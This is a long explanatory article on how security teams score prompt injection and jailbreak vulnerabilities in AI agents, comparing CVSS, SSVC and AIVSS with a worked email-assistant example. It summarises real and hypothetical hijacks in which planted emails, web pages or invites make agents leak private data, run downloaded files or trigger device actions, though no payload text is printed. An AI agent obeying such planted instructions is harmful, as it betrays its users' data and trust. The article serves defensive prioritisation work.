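# How to rate the severity of vulnerabilities in AI agents when demonstrations look crude

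## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI agent, and what makes a demonstration crude?

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker turn a computer system against its owner or users. Security teams hear of more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they rate each one and start with the worst. They have settled methods for rating vulnerabilities in ordinary software, but AI agents are newer, and researchers' reports about them can be hard to take seriously at first because the whole attack may be one sentence of plain English, or may fail 97 times in 100. How much such a demonstration should worry anyone depends on the kind of weakness it exposes and on what people mean by "crude".

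An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can act through, such as email, a browser or a command line. Google describes agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act on their own. The tools matter for security because an agent that goes wrong can use them to email bad text to a stranger or delete a file, while a chatbot can only produce the text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

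A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools have fetched as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone who can get text into the fetched part can try to steer the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this in *Not what you've signed up for*. They took control of Microsoft's Bing Chat and of test applications built on GPT-4 by planting instructions where the systems would retrieve them. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, hold private data and can send messages.

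The underlying problem is older than AI agents. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by writing queries so that the database never interprets the user's text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged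 helper that an outsider may always be able to talk into misusing its privileges.

Developers label the text an agent reads to show which parts come from the user and which from a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model that tool output carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect these labels from the internal activations of several models. They wrapped identical web text in each label in turn, so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. Then they put text written in the style of a user under the tool label, which is where a hijacking email would arrive. In three of the models, the classifiers still scored it as 79% to 88% user text. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time where measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where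 it was highest. Models seem to infer the source of a text largely from its style, which an attacker can choose.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a web page, email or file. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection.

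Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, class jailbreaks as a type of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user supplies the malicious text. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", treats the two as separate. His definition of prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

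Training a model to refuse hateful or dangerous requests does little against injection, because an injected instruction can be as ordinary as "forward this email." Shi and colleagues point out that even a model whose content is completely safe could still obey planted instructions, because they look legitimate to it.

### Where the weakness lies

If an email service shows one customer another customer's inbox because its code confuses their login sessions, that is a code bug. It recurs whenever the same conditions do, and a programmer can find and fix the faulty lines. An AI assistant can be hijacked even when its code has no bugs. The fault is then a model-level weakness, a flaw in how the trained model behaves that can't be traced to a line of code.

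NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a flaw of that sort mostly does not count as a vulnerability. CVE, the public catalogue that assigns identifiers to disclosed software vulnerabilities, covers only weaknesses in a product that violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA says that a model under attack is turning inputs into outputs, as it always does, and that the failure belongs to the application that exposed it without adequate controls. A catalogue entry for the model, in NVIDIA's view, would only restate that models as a class are open to known attacks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted through its training data.

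This helps more with deciding where to file the problem than with deciding whether there is one. An assistant that sends out its user's private data has broken confidentiality, so the assistant, as a product, meets the CVE test. It also meets the broader definition from the US standards agency NIST, quoted by ND-ISAC, a security information-sharing body for the American defense industry: a weakness in a system, its procedures, controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit. The application supplies the power to do harm, as NVIDIA says, but the tendency to obey planted text comes from the model, and every application built on that model inherits it. Classification is also unsettled in CWE, the official catalogue of software weakness types. Its entry on faulty prompt construction warns that indirect injection or jailbreaking may have some other root cause and belong under another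 entry. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a 2025 paper, says the difficulty arises because AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models.

Vendors have avoided the question by looking at effects. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its security impact, with some weight on ease of exploitation, and assesses objectionable content separately. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope for Google's program, but the program pays for data theft and for unauthorized changes to a victim's account. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, confirm that this covers cases caused by indirect prompt injection. Google therefore doesn't pay for a prompt injection alone, but pays up to $15,000 for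 one that takes sensitive data out of one of its main products.

### Severity and risk

A vulnerability's severity depends on how easily someone can exploit it and how bad the consequences would be. Risk combines the likelihood of exploitation with the harm it would do in a given setting; NIST similarly defines it as a function of adverse impact and likelihood. A serious flaw in a program that nobody runs has high severity but poses almost no risk. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the manual for the standard 0 to 10 severity score, states in a heading that the base score measures severity, not risk.

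An agent's setting can change the risk a good deal even when the model stays the same. Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent emails and calendar invitations containing hidden instructions to Google's Gemini assistants, and in the demonstrations the assistants switched on home appliances and started video recordings of the user. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high or critical risk. After Google deployed mitigations, they lowered the rating to between very low and medium.

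### An email assistant that fails 3 times in 100

An example based on a test in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* will make the different senses of "crude" easier to compare. The test is for an agent that can read and send email. The agent gets an invented conversation history in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address and fails if the agent only summarizes the email. The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, so one email has to work against many possible histories.

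In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives a current commercial email assistant a mailbox full of made-up messages. She sends it one email containing an instruction hidden from human readers, written as a single plain sentence she hasn't tried to refine. She runs the test 100 times, with a different invented history each time. The assistant writes a summary in every run, but in 3 runs it also forwards the private data to her. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal, is therefore 3%.

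That figure is in a realistic range. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The comparison is loose because the competition pooled many attacks by people of very different skill. To count, an attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply.

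### Six kinds of crudeness

A demonstration with a *simple payload* (the payload is the text that the attacker plants) is the kind that people find easiest to dismiss, but probably the kind they should take most seriously. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger took over an agent that operated a desktop computer, using a web page with one plainly worded request to download and run a file. This gave him remote control of the machine. Willison called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". An attack with a simple payload needs little skill, which Greshake and colleagues saw as an incentive for real attackers. Attackers can also improve on it, since people who adapt an attack to its target often do much better. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases to filter out payloads, because there are endless ways to say the same thing.

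A *low success rate* lowers the danger to any one user on any one day, but it protects a population much less. If the 3% held across ten thousand mailboxes, the same email would take data from about 300 of them, and email costs almost nothing to send. Repeating the attack on a single target also helps the attacker, though how much depends on why the attack fails. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried attacks on five tasks against a model from October 2024. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised average success from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the failures must have been concentrated in some cases. The email assistant's 3% could likewise be a small chance in every mailbox, or a near certainty in a few unusual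 ones and no chance elsewhere. Running the attack once on each of 100 different histories cannot show which.

A demonstration against a *weak or outdated target model* deserves some discount. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that when researchers replayed the competition's attacks on other models, those that had beaten robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models. But a more capable model is not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model in its day, had the highest attack success rate in the competition at 8.5%, against 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, and that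 a model too weak to carry out the attacker's request can appear secure.

A *staged environment* leaves out whatever stands between the model and the outside world in a real product. Shi and colleagues tested the model directly and note that deployed versions of Gemini have further safeguards, which change the success rate. The researcher's made-up mailbox has the same limitation if, for example, the real service screens incoming mail before the assistant reads it. Staging is a reason to lower the estimate for the product and a fairly good reason to test the product, but it does little to weaken the finding about the model.

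Researchers often choose a *harmless effect* simply to avoid doing damage. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger, through downloading and running a malicious script, to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. All of them begin with the same hijack. Severity therefore depends on what the agent's tools would allow, and David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. A hijacked assistant that can only read mail can do less damage. In a demonstration that SecurityWeek describes, a hidden instruction made Gemini add a false password warning to an email summary, but the victim still had to telephone the attacker. However, CAISI's success rates differed widely between tasks, so a hijack that sends a harmless email may not succeed as often at stealing files.

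*Unrealistic access* means that the attacker in the test knew or controlled more than a real one would. Entrants in the competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than a forecast of real-world attacks. Two of the three automated attacks in Google's framework use the target's probability of complying as a guide, which an ordinary sender of email would not see. The third uses only the target's text replies. The researcher in the example knew only that users ask for summaries, which a real attacker could learn by opening an account and practicing on it.

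These properties do not form a single scale of crudeness. A demonstration with a one-sentence payload and a harmless effect may point to a serious vulnerability, and may matter much more than a polished demonstration that took weeks of expert work and inside access to an old model.

### The dispute

Some security specialists hold that a crude demonstration exposes a design flaw that others will exploit more skilfully. David C cites SQL injection as a precedent. Hackers described it in the 1990s, developers built databases into websites without guarding against it, and attacks peaked around 2010 after years of breaches. He fears a similar wave as companies put language models into most applications, but prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fixed completely. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, is not much more hopeful, writing in *Google Workspace’s continuous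 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

Others reason from ordinary software, where most demonstrations never become attacks. At a forum of the CVE Program (2026) in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that the number of disclosures keeps growing while attackers weaponize only a narrower subset. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued there that attackers' behavior is a better guide to priorities than the volume of reports. On this view, a team that treats every clever demonstration as an emergency will respond too late to real emergencies.

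Both sides could be right about their own evidence, since a flaw can be permanent even if most demonstrations of it go unused. However, the forum's speakers were talking mainly about bugs that a vendor can patch one at a time, and it is unclear whether their experience applies to a weakness that remains after a patch. The design-flaw argument also implies that another proof that an agent can be hijacked adds little, since entrants in the competition hijacked all 13 models at least once. Whether a new demonstration deserves attention depends on how much effort the attack took, how often it worked, and what the agent had permission to do.

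## Can the severity scores used for software be applied to AI agents?

Security teams usually rate software vulnerabilities with CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current specification, defines scores of 4.0 or more as Medium, 7.0 or more as High and 9.0 or more as Critical. Analysts have already used CVSS to score prompt injection in a commercial assistant. It represents the damage a hijacked agent can do fairly well. It is much less able to represent how often the hijack works or how polished the demonstration was, and it has no natural way to score a jailbreak that only produces harmful text.

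### How version 4.0 builds a score

An analyst starts with eleven base metrics, which should stay constant over time and across users. Five of them describe how easy the vulnerability is to exploit:

- *Attack vector* is how close the attacker has to get, from anywhere on the internet to physical contact with the device.
- *Attack complexity* is Low unless the attacker must get around a built-in security measure or obtain a secret such as an encryption key.
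- *Attack requirements* is Present if success also depends on conditions in the running system that nobody put there for security, such as the timing of two processes.
- *Privileges required* is the access the attacker needs beforehand. An account that anyone can open does not count.
- *User interaction* is None, Passive if the victim only does something ordinary such as opening a page, or Active if the victim does something deliberate such as dismissing a warning.

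The other six metrics describe the damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, first for the vulnerable system and then for any "subsequent system" that the attack harms through it.

FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly, and to score a reasonable worst case that they are confident an attacker could reach. The base metrics therefore rate the vulnerability rather than the demonstration. If a researcher makes an agent send a harmless email, the analyst should still consider what else the agent could have sent. A payload of one plain sentence is a reason to choose Low for attack complexity, which raises the score, even if the payload looks unimpressive.

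Version 4.0 turns these choices into a number using expert comparisons rather than a simple formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets, and used the resulting order to assign the scores. Small adjustments separate the combinations within a set. An organization that uses the software can then override the base metrics to reflect its own defenses and fill in the threat group, whose only metric is exploit maturity.

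### Exploit maturity in versions 4.0 and 3.1

An organization rates exploit maturity as Unreported if it knows of no attacks and no public exploit code. It chooses Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public but it knows of no attacks and no tools that make attacking easier. It chooses Attacked if someone has reported an attack, even a failed one, or if such tools exist.

If nobody fills in the metric, the calculation treats the vulnerability as Attacked. Vendors and public databases typically supply only the base metrics, so a published version 4.0 score is usually calculated as if attacks had happened, whether or not any have. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding threat information.

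CVSS version 3.1 distinguished crude exploits from reliable ones. FIRST defined proof-of-concept code as code that does not work in all situations and "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", and functional code as code that works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. The analyst multiplied the base score by 0.91 if exploitation was unproven, 0.94 for a proof of concept, 0.97 for functional code and 1 for High, the top value. High included code that works every time, but also attacks that need no exploit code and whose details are widely available. A prompt injection in plain English could arguably qualify as High on the second ground, even if it works so rarely that it looks like a proof of concept.

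The Exploit Maturity metric in CVSS version 4.0 has no value for functional code, so it cannot show how crude a demonstration is. An email that hijacks an assistant 3 times in 100 and one that hijacks it every time are both rated Proof-of-Concept once a researcher publishes them, as long as nobody has attacked with them or built a tool around them.

This makes little difference to most scores, because the gap between 0.94 and 0.97 comes to at most 0.3 points before rounding, and FIRST accepted errors of up to 0.5 points when it fitted the version 3.1 formula to expert judgement. The gap could still change a label, since a base score of 9.3 became 8.8 (High) with a proof of concept and 9.1 (Critical) with functional code. The new criterion, whether anyone has attacked, is also easier to apply consistently than the old one, how well an exploit works. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System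 Version 4.0* also lists the removal of "code" from the metric's name, which suits prompt injection, although the definition of Proof-of-Concept still refers to exploit code.

### Scoring the email assistant

In the running example, a researcher's email with a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward private data in 3 of the 100 runs in which the user asks for a summary. The table shows a reasonable way to score this under version 4.0 and where another analyst could score it differently.

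| Metric | Reasonable value | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | |
| Attack complexity | Low | High, if the model's training against injection is a security measure that the email gets around |
| Attack requirements | Present | None, if the analyst disregards the failed runs |
| Privileges required | None | |
| User interaction | Passive | None, if the assistant summarizes new mail without a request |
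| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | Low, if the data is trivial; None, if it came from a separate system |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | None | Low, because the assistant sends a message the user did not request |
| Availability, vulnerable system | None | |
| Losses in subsequent systems | None | High for confidentiality, if the data came from a separate system |
| Exploit maturity | Unreported | Proof-of-Concept, once the researcher publishes the email |

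A 3% success rate belongs under attack requirements, where FIRST's example is an attack that someone may have to launch several times before it works. FIRST does not count the number of attempts an attacker needs as part of attack complexity. It reserves high attack complexity for defenses that always stop an attacker who does nothing to overcome them. The developer trained the model to resist injection, but this email got through three times without any refinement, so that training does not seem to qualify.

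The choice between these two metrics does not affect the score, because version 4.0 gives the same result for low complexity with requirements present as for high complexity with no requirements. The main limitation is that attack requirements has only two values, so an attack that works 3% of the time and one that works 60% of the time both get Present. The metric also cannot show how easily the sender could try many mailboxes. FIRST has a supplemental metric called Automatable for attacks that can be repeated across many targets, but it does not change the score.

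Deciding where the vulnerable system ends is harder. FIRST treats a product that serves a purpose for its customer, and any component that serves only that product, as one system. The email assistant is such a product, but the model inside it may also serve many other products. If the user told the assistant a passport number, the loss counts as an impact on the assistant. If the assistant fetched the number from a mailbox that the user also opens directly, the mail service is arguably a subsequent system.

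Version 3.1 makes the effect of these choices easy to see, because FIRST published a formula that anyone can work through by hand. With the attack coming over the network, low complexity, no privileges and a user who has to ask for a summary, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The 0.56 stands for a high loss of confidentiality. The two parts add up to 6.43 before rounding, and FIRST rounds upwards, so the score is 6.5. Version 3.1 has no attack requirements metric, so an analyst who wants to register the failures must choose high complexity. In place of subsequent systems it has a metric called scope, which is Changed when the damage crosses into resources that a different authority controls. The same formulas, with integrity and availability left at None, give these base scores:

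| When the assistant reads the email | Attack complexity | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary | Low | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| User asks for a summary | High | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Assistant summarizes automatically | Low | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Assistant summarizes automatically | High | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Products do differ in whether they summarize automatically, but the ratings for complexity and scope depend on interpretation. Those two ratings alone can move the example assistant's score from 5.3 to 7.4. Exploit maturity has a much smaller effect. A proof of concept would lower a score of 6.5 to 6.2, and functional code would lower it to 6.4.

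A severity score for an AI agent can also go out of date. FIRST intends base metrics to stay constant, and with ordinary software they usually can, because a vulnerability belongs to particular versions of a program. But the company behind an online assistant may change the model every week without telling anyone, so the 3% describes one model on one day. A week later, the same email might succeed more often or not at all. A score for a model-level weakness therefore needs a date and, if possible, a model version. Version 3.1 let analysts record whether a fix was temporary or official, but FIRST retired that metric in version 4.0. Customers can override the base metrics to account for a defense, but only if they know it exists.

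### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The official description, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces, says only that "AI command injection" let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. In their severity scores, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) agreed that the attacker needed no account, the victim did not have to do anything, the attack complexity was low and the loss of confidentiality was high.

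Microsoft and NVD nevertheless scored it differently under version 3.1. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft's score as 9.3, or Critical, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists NVD's as 7.5, or High. Microsoft recorded a changed scope and a low loss of integrity, and NVD recorded neither. Starting from NVD's 7.5, the integrity loss alone would raise the score to 8.2, and the change of scope alone would raise it to 8.6. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where Copilot ends and other systems begin, which is also the hardest judgement in the email example.

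Neither organization had to state how often the attack worked, because the score has no metric for it. A low complexity rating implies that an attacker can expect repeated success, but readers cannot tell from the score whether the attack works half the time or every time.

Microsoft also marked exploit code as unproven and the vulnerability as officially fixed, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same reduction for another Copilot vulnerability with identical metrics. Tenable's page now links to several public code repositories, including one with "Exploit" in its name. The name doesn't prove that the code works, but if the code does work, "unproven" is out of date, and changing it to "proof of concept" would raise the score from 8.1 to 8.4.

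The record also shows that a score gives customers little information about an online service. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, labels Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and has only a dash for the affected version, so customers cannot check whether they run a vulnerable one. A version 4.0 score might have settled the question of scope, because it lists the losses in each system separately, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, still marked that score as pending in August 2025.

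### What happened when researchers scored AI threats

EchoLeak is a single case, but *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) covers 52 threats to systems built on language models. It presents a concrete hypothetical attack for each threat and rates it with both the base metrics of CVSS version 3.1 and the risk rating method of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The OWASP method scores twelve factors from 0 to 9, including the attacker's skill and motive, and combines them into a likelihood and an impact.

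The two methods often disagreed, and OWASP's rating was usually higher. It rated six threats Critical, including theft of access keys and an infection that spreads between agents, while CVSS rated none Critical. Theft of a user's data got 3.1 (Low) from CVSS and High from OWASP. EchoLeak also exposed data, but it scored 7.5 or 9.3 under the same version of CVSS. For data theft, Moia and colleagues had assumed high complexity, a necessary action by the user and a low loss of confidentiality. For EchoLeak, NVD and Microsoft assumed low complexity, no user action and a high loss of confidentiality. The scores depend heavily on the scenario an analyst has in mind, and Moia and colleagues call theirs reference points that reflect their own interpretation.

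CVSS also failed to separate attacks that are carried out quite differently. It gave the same score, 7.6, to nine jailbreaking methods, ranging from asking the model to play a role to using a second language model that keeps revising the attack in response to the target's answers. OWASP rated the two methods that use a second model Medium and the other seven High, mainly because those two scored lower on a factor that reflects the resources an attacker needs. Rating the simpler attacks higher seems right if more people can carry them out.

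OWASP's labels can also be inconsistent. Moia and colleagues multiplied likelihood by impact to see how the values were distributed, and found a threat at 33.1 labeled Medium and another at 24.4 labeled High. This happens because OWASP sorts likelihood and impact into bands separately, then bases the label on the two bands. Some of the disagreement with CVSS may come from the boundaries between bands rather than from OWASP accounting for AI better.

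Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, compared CVSS with a scale designed for agents. They studied "skills", add-ons that give an agent new tools and instructions. A language model read each skill and chose its CVSS version 4.0 metrics, and the standard calculation turned them into a score. The model also rated five properties from 0 to 3: how easily someone could override the skill's instructions (IFR), how sensitive its data was (DG), how hard its actions were to undo (AI), how far harm could spread (BR), and how much more dangerous it became in combination with other skills (CA). These make up the Skill Agentic Risk Score, or SARS:

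SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

The table shows the mean CVSS scores that Hossain and colleagues reported for a labeled set of 100 skills, 78 of them malicious. The SARS column gives the result of applying their formula to the mean ratings in each category.

| Category | Mean CVSS v4.0 | Mean SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.2 | 6.3 |
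| Privilege abuse | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.8 | 5.1 |

Hossain and colleagues emphasize the gap for data exposure and supply chain attacks, which are Low on CVSS but Medium on SARS. They attribute it to dangers that exist only in a skill's natural-language instructions. But the two scales rank the categories in the same order except for the last two, which change places. The choice of scale would therefore have little effect on the order in which a team fixes vulnerabilities, but a large effect on which ones it fixes under a rule such as "fix everything above 4.0".

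There are also reasons not to judge CVSS by its low averages. CVSS rates weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, but a malicious skill is itself the attack, so the language model was using CVSS to rate something it wasn't designed for. The averages probably also include many zeros. On the project's public leaderboard, only 536 of 1,299 evaluations had a CVSS score above zero, but 164 of those were High or Critical, compared with 48 on SARS. The leaderboard's mean CVSS score also varied with the model doing the scoring. It was 3.35 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.52 for Mixtral-8x7B, although the models did not all score the same number of skills.

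One skill on the leaderboard, which controls a Windows desktop, got a CVSS score of 10.0 and a SARS of 8.0. The language model set the skill's exploit maturity to Attacked, even though it had only read the skill's files and could not observe any attacks. Leaving that field blank would have produced the same score.

SARS depends even less on demonstrations. Hossain and colleagues give a score of 7.2 to an imaginary skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages, without anyone attacking it. OWASP's AIVSS is another attempt to cover what CVSS leaves out, and it adds features of AI agents to a CVSS score.

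### Where the impact metrics fit

The best argument for CVSS is that it already covers most of the harm a hijacked agent can do. Leaking an inbox is a loss of confidentiality, changing a file or sending a payment is a loss of integrity, and deleting the only copy of something is a loss of availability. An analyst can rate these losses without knowing anything about language models. For example, Microsoft and NVD both rated the loss of confidentiality from EchoLeak as high.

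Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) take this argument further in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* They cite earlier work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS scores vary too little when applied to individual attacks on language models, which matches the nine identical jailbreak scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore score the whole route an attacker takes through a system. They drew attack trees for a medical assistant and gave each step the exploitability score of a comparable software vulnerability. They use the score of the easiest option where the attacker has several, and of the hardest step where every step is necessary. They add the impact once, at the end.

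Researchers found five ways an attacker could reach a model's input to corrupt its medical advice through prompt injection, with exploitability scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest, malware on a user's computer, scored 3.89, as did the injection itself. A high loss of integrity added 3.60, for a total of 7.5.

The method shows where a defense would block several routes at once, which a single score cannot do, but it does not make CVSS more sensitive to reliability. The total is the same 7.5 that NVD gave EchoLeak, since version 3.1 gives that score to any attack with the easiest exploitability values and one high loss within a single scope. A route with five difficult steps also scores the same as a route with one. If the hospital adds a filter that raises the complexity of the injection from low to high, the score falls to 5.9 whether the filter stops half of all attempts or nearly all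 of them.

The score for a jailbreak that only produces harmful text can depend on how the analyst defines "integrity". When a user persuades a chatbot to write abuse or explain how to make a weapon, no private data need leak and the service keeps running. Moia and colleagues count this as a high loss of integrity, because the model no longer behaves as its developers intended. With the exploitability values they chose, a high loss of integrity and no other damage would score 6.5. But FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness of information and gives unauthorized changes to data as the standard case of its loss, and a jailbreak need not change any stored data. An analyst who rejects the broader reading may therefore find no impact, in which case the version 3.1 formula gives a score of zero.

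CVSS 4.0 lets users record danger to human safety, but FIRST limits this to injuries that are a predictable result of exploiting the vulnerability. That would suit a prompt-injected agent that controls medical equipment, but it suits dangerous instructions poorly, because any injury depends on what the reader later decides to do. The harm may be serious, but CVSS measures damage to computer systems and what depends on them, so a developer needs some other way to rate the content.

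### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions, and the answers determine an action, such as monitoring the vulnerability or fixing it immediately. In CVE records, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes its answers to three of the questions: whether exploitation is absent, demonstrated by a public proof of concept, or active; whether attackers could automate the attack; and whether the technical impact is partial or total.

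According to the history kept by Genevois Informatique, the SSVC answers for EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 were no exploitation, automatable, and partial impact. GCVE has a decision from 14 June with the impact changed to total. SSVC evidently still requires judgement, but it makes it easy to see which answer was revised, whereas a single score would have shown only a different number.

A public proof of concept, however crude, raises the answer to SSVC's exploitation question by one step. If the researcher published her email, the assistant's entry would change from "no exploitation" to "public proof of concept", just as it would for an email that worked every time. SSVC's guidance also allows the answer "public proof of concept" when a method of exploitation is already well known. That could apply to almost any agent open to prompt injection, in which case another demonstration would not change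 the answer.

The automation question addresses the 3% more directly. Mass mailing is easy to automate, so an analyst could reasonably answer yes even though the email rarely works on any one person. Together with the public proof of concept, that answer would justify more urgency for an assistant with access to sensitive mail than for one that handles newsletters. The exploitation answer would change to active only with evidence of a real attack. SSVC does not estimate how likely such an attack is. For ordinary software, EPSS does this by forecasting exploitation over the next 30 days.

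## How do scoring schemes written for AI treat an unpolished demonstration?

Since 2023, several organizations have written rating schemes for AI. Most would rate a crude attack on an agent almost as high as a polished one, and some would rate it higher, because an attack that anyone could type is easier to repeat. OWASP's AIVSS adds points for the agent's features, while Microsoft and Google look mainly at what the attacker gets. Two scales for jailbreaks give poor results lower ratings, but they don't cover an assistant that leaks its user's mail.

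### How AIVSS builds a score

AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, starts from a CVSS version 4.0 base score and raises it according to how much power and freedom the agent has. Huang (2026), the project's lead, announced draft version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) listed version 1.0 as expected in 2026, but version 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

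OWASP argues that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in passive software. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a reporting tool. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what the data means and email it to a competitor without anyone's help.

An analyst rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten features, which OWASP calls amplification factors. The table paraphrases what 0 and 1 mean for each factor and gives a plausible rating for the email assistant from the running example, which forwarded private data in 3 of 100 test runs.

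| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Language | Only structured inputs control the agent | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
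| Non-determinism | The same input always has the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent takes on new roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | It coordinates with many other agents | 0 |
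| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | The agent can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

The ratings add up to a factor sum, which is 5 here and could be at most 10. Two formulas turn it into a score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS (Agentic AI Risk Score) is the number of points that the agent's features add to the CVSS score. The first bracket is 10 minus the CVSS score, so the features can raise the total to 10 but no higher. The threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has demonstrated or used the attack, and the mitigation factor depends on the defenses.

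Suppose the email assistant has a CVSS base score of 6.0, no effective defenses and a published demonstration, which carries a multiplier of 0.97. The base score is 4 points below the maximum of 10, and a factor sum of 5 adds half of that gap, or 2 points. The multiplier reduces those 2 points to 1.94, for a total of 7.94. AIVSS rounds this to 7.9, which is High on the same bands that CVSS uses.

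### What the threat multiplier does to a crude demonstration

The multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are actively exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The first published demonstration therefore moves the multiplier 94% of the way from 0.50 to 1.00.

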